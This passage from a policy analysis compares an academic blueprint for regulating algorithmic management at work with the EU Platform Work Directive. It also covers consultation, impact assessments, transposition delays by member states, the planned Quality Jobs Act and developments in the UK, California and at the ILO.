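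Aloisi and De Stefano cite the experiment as showing that consultation preserved productivity and improved job quality. That is slightly too strong, because the finding rests on participants' opinions of a simulation rather than months of output from a working factory. Milanez calls for research with more participants, sectors and countries.

The result is harder to apply to option 7 because the experiment took place in Germany, where works councils already have co-determination rights over technology that monitors workers' behaviour or performance. Managers there may listen because they know the council can block a system. The experiment shows that discussion can produce a better design, but not that managers would make the same concessions to representatives who have no veto.

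Co-determination has worked in at least one large company. Haipeter and colleagues (2024) report that the group works council at Deutsche Telekom has reached several agreements with management on digital technology since 2016. They find that the council's involvement had important effects on how the company introduced AI. But Deutsche Telekom is widely recognised as an example of good practice, so its experience is a poor guide to the average firm.

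Stronger rights would not remove every obstacle. In *Worker voice and algorithmic management in post-Brexit Britain*, Collins and Atkinson (2023) point out that union representatives may lack the expertise to question a complex system. Employers often buy software from outside suppliers and may be unable to change how it works. The union has no relationship with those suppliers. In the warehouse, the employer might control the threshold of 60 but not how the software measures pauses. Representatives would then have most influence before the purchase, when the employer can still choose another product.

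Collins and Atkinson also show that a right to bargain can be narrow. When a British union wins recognition through the statutory procedure, the employer has to negotiate with it over pay, hours and holidays, but nothing else. Those subjects cover software that sets pay rates or shift patterns, but not software for recruitment, discipline or evaluation. A union with enough support could strike to widen the list of subjects. Giving workers a bargaining right over algorithmic management would therefore require changing that list as well as strengthening unions.

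Adams (2024), in *Algorithmic Management*, takes a more radical position than in the article with Wenckebach. She cites the blueprint among reform proposals that, she argues, assume law can solve these problems. She wants to replace capitalism, and few supporters of the blueprint would judge employment law by that aim. But she also observes that monitoring and unpredictable schedules make it harder for workers to organise, which matters to those supporters too. Consultation, co-determination and bargaining all depend on organised workers, so the software can weaken the people who are supposed to keep it in check.

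### What would a yearly impact assessment catch?

An impact assessment can reveal problems that no single decision shows. In the shortlisting experiment, a participant was unlikely to spot bias from a few résumés, but anyone who compared hundreds of recommendations would have seen it at once. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, therefore recommend additional impact assessments. Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend regular checks for bias in decisions that people make with AI support.

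Some harms also appear only once people are working with a system. In another article in the special issue, *Making algorithmic management safe and healthy for workers* (2023), Aude Cefaliello, Phoebe Moore and Robert Donoghue examine psychosocial risks, such as stress from constant monitoring. They argue that existing and proposed EU rules draw mainly on a tradition of "safety by design" and so focus on the product more than its use, the same weakness that Adams-Prassl finds in the AI Act. They call for a separate EU law on algorithmic management.

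The warehouse software could pass every technical test before delivery and still cause this kind of harm. If the employer raised the target before Christmas, workers might start skipping breaks to keep their scores above 60. The developer could not have measured that in advance. Option 8 addresses this better than a one-off product check because it would require the employer to repeat the assessment every year and include psychosocial risks.

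A year between assessments can still be too long. An employer that did its assessment in June could introduce a harsher target in November and not examine the effects until the following summer. Option 7 would require consultation about the change, but option 8 does not expressly require a new assessment. The 2026 brief also does not require the first assessment to take place before the system goes live. Aloisi and De Stefano would require employers to assess risks before introducing a system and throughout its use.

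In *Algorithmic management: Assessing the impacts of AI at work* (2023), Kelly-Lyth and Anna Thomas consider when assessments should happen, who should take part and what procedure to follow. They propose judging systems against the Good Work Charter, which combines legal and ethical principles for the workplace. The charter would give assessors criteria beyond data protection, the focus of the assessments that the GDPR already requires before high-risk processing.

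Kelly-Lyth and Thomas also argue that impact assessments should complement and inform an overarching set of rules. Option 8 needs such rules because it contains no express duty to fix or switch off a system. An employer could report that its targets were exhausting workers and its safeguards were inadequate, then carry on. Publication would put some pressure on the employer, although it might try to redact the targets as commercial detail. Worker representatives and regulators would see the full version, but they would need another legal rule to force a change, such as the duty to suspend harmful systems that Aloisi and De Stefano propose.

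## How much of the blueprint has become law?

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, is the closest match to the blueprint in existing law. Seven of the blueprint's eight options have a counterpart in the directive, though often a weaker one. But the directive covers only work organised through digital labour platforms, such as food delivery and ride-hailing apps. Only four of the 27 member states had written it into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026.

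### How the directive compares with the eight options

The table compares the options, as Adams-Prassl words them in the 2026 brief, with Directive (EU) 2024/2831.

| Option | Article | Match | Main difference in the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bans on some monitoring | 7 | Weaker | Covers personal data only |
| 2. Fewer legal bases | None | Absent | Only a recital rejects consent |
| 3. Notice to each worker | 9 | Weaker | Main parameters only, and no yearly notice |
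| 4. Information and claims for representatives | 9, 19 | Equal, except on individual data | Each worker must ask the platform to send their data |
| 5. No automated dismissals | 10(5) | Equal or wider | Also covers suspended and restricted accounts |
| 6. Explanation, review and correction | 11 | Weaker | Correction only if the decision infringes a right |
| 7. Consultation | 13 | Weaker | Only new systems and "substantial changes" |
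| 8. Impact assessments | 8, 10, 12 | Weaker | Every two years, with no duty to publish |

Article 7 contains most of the bans in option 1. A platform may not collect personal data about people while they are neither working nor offering to work, process their private conversations, or use personal data to predict whether they will exercise rights such as joining a union. Some of Article 7's bans are stricter than those in option 1. Option 1 would forbid emotional manipulation, whereas Article 7 forbids processing any personal data on a person's emotional state. It also forbids using personal data to infer someone's health, migration status or religious beliefs.

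It covers only personal data, so a platform could still use anonymous figures to predict where couriers were likely to strike, a practice that option 1 would forbid.

No article corresponds to **option 2**. Only recital 39 reflects it, by rejecting consent as a basis for processing platform workers' data. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties of their own. Platforms can also still rely on legitimate interests, the basis on which the court in Hannover let Amazon monitor warehouse workers constantly. By leaving out option 2, however, legislators avoided the difficulty it creates for software like BT's, which is useful but perhaps not strictly necessary.

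The directive requires less disclosure than option 3, but may work better because workers get shorter notices. Platforms must disclose a system's main parameters and their relative importance, rather than every input and correlation. By their first working day, workers receive a concise account of the systems that directly affect them, and they can ask for the full version. Worker representatives get the full version automatically, before the platform starts using the system.

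Article 17 also partly fills a gap in **option 4**, which has no express duty to give representatives anonymous statistics. Under the directive, representatives can request the average weekly hours and average income of people who regularly work through the platform, without anyone's consent. These averages would not show whether couriers who reject orders later get worse ones. Representatives need individual records for that, and each worker has to ask the platform to send theirs, so the platform still learns who is helping the union.

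Suppose a courier's phone keeps losing its signal, the app records the gaps as delays, and the software recommends suspending the courier's account. Article 10 of the directive requires a person to make that decision. The blueprint's Option 5 would not apply, because it covers only termination. The directive does not specify how carefully the person must consider the case, so a six-second approval might be enough. But it requires platforms to give the staff who oversee these systems the authority to override them, and it forbids punishing those staff for doing their job.

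Article 11 then entitles the courier to written reasons by the day the suspension starts, a conversation with a competent contact person, and a reply to any request for review within two weeks. The platform must correct the decision if it infringes the courier's rights. **Option 6** is broader because it would require correction whenever the facts or reasons are wrong. The difference may be small in this case, since the directive counts data protection among those rights and the GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data about themselves. It would matter more if the platform had drawn a foolish conclusion from accurate data.

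The deadlines in Article 11 are poorly coordinated. A platform has two weeks to answer a request for review, but must correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of making it. A courier who requests a review ten days after the decision could receive an answer on day 24, ten days after the deadline for correction. National laws should make clear that the duty to correct continues after that deadline.

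Consultation under **option 7** covers any change likely to affect working conditions, which is a lower threshold than the directive's. But Article 13 of the directive also gives representatives help from an expert of their choice, which option 7 does not. The platform pays for the expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country and the cost is proportionate. This partly addresses Collins and Atkinson's concern that union representatives may lack the expertise to question a complex system.

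The directive's impact evaluations are less frequent than those in option 8, and platforms can keep them from the public. Unlike option 8, however, the directive requires a platform to act if an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights. If appropriate, the platform must modify the system or switch it off. Article 12 also forbids platforms to use these systems in ways that put undue pressure on their workers.

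### Who the directive protects

The directive's main limit is its scope. A company counts as a digital labour platform only if it meets four conditions:

- It provides a service at least partly by electronic means, such as an app.
- It does so at a customer's request.
- Organising paid work by individuals is a necessary part of the service.
- It uses automated systems to monitor people or to make or support decisions about them.

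The directive does not cover supermarkets that schedule their cashiers with similar software, or ordinary warehouses. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026).

Not all of those people get every protection. The rules based on data protection, including the monitoring bans, the duty to disclose and the requirement for a human decision, also apply to the self-employed. The rules on consultation and on health and safety apply only to people with an employment relationship. Platforms typically treat the people who work through them as freelancers, so whether those people get the consultation and safety protections often depends on the directive's legal presumption of employment. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that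 the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

Data protection authorities enforce the data protection aspects of Articles 7 to 11 and can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Which countries met the deadline?

Each member state must write a directive's rules into its own law, a step known as transposition. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had done so by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to a count by the news site EUobserver reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). About ten other states had finished consultations or published work plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only three states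 the day before the deadline, a count that left out Lithuania.

A month earlier, Germany was still at an early stage. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) report in *Employees without Employers* that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had called on the federal government to present a draft bill. On deadline day, the Commission urged member states to transpose the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Member states that miss the deadline risk fines.

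The delay matters in practice because a directive binds states, and a worker generally cannot enforce it against a private company. A courier in Germany whose app suspends their account can still use the GDPR and German employment law, but cannot demand the two-week review in Article 11 until Germany legislates. Late transposition could also bring weaker laws. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that unions warn other countries plan to weaken existing labour laws. Under Article 26, governments cannot use the directive to justify reducing the general level of protection that platform workers already have.

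### Did the blueprint influence the directive?

The similarities between the two do not show that the blueprint influenced the law. The Commission proposed the law in 2021, as the proposal's reference number in the European Parliament's *Improving working conditions in platform work* (2024) confirms, and the blueprint appeared in April 2023. Some of the ideas are older than the proposal, since a Spanish law passed earlier in 2021 requires companies to tell worker representatives about the algorithms that affect working conditions.

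The team could still have influenced the final text, since negotiations continued until 2024 and members of the European Parliament and Commission officials had attended its workshop on a draft of the blueprint. Some wording in the directive and the 2026 brief is almost identical, but the team may have borrowed it from the law, since the brief came out 20 months later and cites the directive as a precedent. Both call for an evaluation of "possible risks of work-related accidents", together with psychosocial and ergonomic risks.

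Silberman also commented directly on the proposal in *Fortifying the algorithmic management provisions in the proposed Platform Work Directive* (2023), written with the technology law scholar Michael Veale and the computer scientist Reuben Binns and published in the same special issue as the blueprint. They judged the provisions well drafted overall, but expected fierce lobbying and resistance, first in the legislative process and later in implementation and enforcement. Mainly to protect the text, they identified tensions and possible misinterpretations that legislators should deal with early. Crediting them with a particular change in the final law would require evidence from the negotiations, such as an amendment whose sponsor cited their article.

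There is stronger evidence that policymakers listen to the team than that the team has led them to change a law. In the University of Oxford's *Regulating algorithmic management to ensure a fairer future for workers*, Justin Nogarede of the Friedrich Ebert Foundation credits the team with helping his Brussels office bring policymakers, regulators and practitioners together. Nogarede has worked with the team and co-wrote the study of workers' data rights with Gaudio, and the university has an interest in showing that its research has an impact.

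The team's clearest link to a government is in Spain. The host of a podcast from the University of Oxford (2026) said that Adams-Prassl had been advising the Spanish government on workplace democracy, including the use of AI at work. Yolanda Díaz, Spain's labour minister, was also due to speak just before Adams-Prassl presented the iManage proposals in Oxford on 25 June 2026, according to the programme in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Reimagining the Future of Work* (2026). Spain could promote the proposals in EU negotiations, but its government may not follow the advice.

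### Will the EU extend the rules to every workplace?

Members of the team called for a broader directive on algorithmic management in *WIRED* in January 2023, before the blueprint appeared. On 17 December 2025, the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for workplaces in general. These rules are now most likely to come through the Quality Jobs Act, a planned EU law on working conditions. In July 2026, the Commission opened the second stage of its consultation on the Act. EU treaties require it to consult employers' organisations and trade unions in two stages before it proposes social legislation.

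Aloisi and De Stefano report that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for the Act, hoped to see it adopted in early December with a chapter on algorithmic management. The Commission is now due to publish the Act on 15 December 2026, according to Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026), and trade unions are asking the Commission to rework the text.

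Unions want the law for different reasons. In Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026), Finnish unions argue that digital monitoring is already part of everyday work while legislation lags behind. Susanna Salovaara, who runs the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, fears that the political climate will weaken the reforms. On 1 December, 800 workers from construction, transport, hospitality and the food industry rallied outside the Commission's headquarters. The construction federation EFBWW lists their main demands as limits on subcontracting, regulation of labour intermediation and stronger inspections. If the Commission has to make concessions, some unions may put other demands ahead of the chapter on algorithms.

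Employers have a reasonable argument for delaying a new law. The AI Act's duties for employment systems do not start until December 2027, and most member states have yet to transpose the Platform Work Directive, so nobody knows how well either will work. Another law would add costs, especially for small firms. Surveys also suggest that companies fully automate few decisions and that most managers find the tools useful. Legislators could learn from the platform sector before imposing similar rules on every employer.

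The case for acting now is that waiting would not close the gaps that Aloisi and De Stefano find in existing law. Even if the rules for delivery apps worked well, the directive would still not require an ordinary retailer to disclose its scheduling software.

Waiting would also delay new rights for workers outside the platform economy. The Platform Work Directive took about five years from proposal to transposition deadline. On the same timetable, rules proposed in December 2026 would apply from late 2031. The Commission does not have to review the directive until December 2029, and if it waited for that review before proposing rules, these workers might get no new rights until late 2034. An earlier law with a review clause would protect them sooner and still let legislators correct mistakes.

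The Commission could start from the directive's chapter on algorithmic management, which member states have already agreed to. Extending that chapter to all employers would enact versions of most of the blueprint. The ban on misusing anonymous data in option 1 and the limits on legal bases in option 2 are not in the chapter and would require new agreement.

### What has happened outside the EU?

In June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, adopted a treaty on decent working conditions in the gig economy. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it a major step towards protecting millions of workers. Silberman advised the International Trade Union Confederation on its part in the negotiations. The treaty will bind only the countries that ratify it. Like the EU directive, it concerns platform work.

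The UK has moved away from the blueprint. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes the UK GDPR's restriction on automated decisions, letting companies make more of their significant decisions by software alone if they offer safeguards such as human review on request. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, wants stricter rules. In *UK is "losing race against time" to regulate AI in the workplace*, it called its own draft bill a "ready-to-go" legal blueprint and warned that the UK could become an international outlier. The bill has no legal force unless Parliament passes it.

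California is a weaker precedent than the 2026 brief suggests. The brief gives five examples of "employment law in California", including a ban on using emotion recognition in employment decisions, a duty to correct inaccurate data and a compulsory impact assessment. Its notes cite only AB 1651 for these, a 2022 bill that did not pass. The examples therefore show how legislators might draft such rules, not what California employers have to do. This matters most for options 5, 6 and 8 and the purpose-based ban in option 1, where California is the brief's only example from outside Europe.
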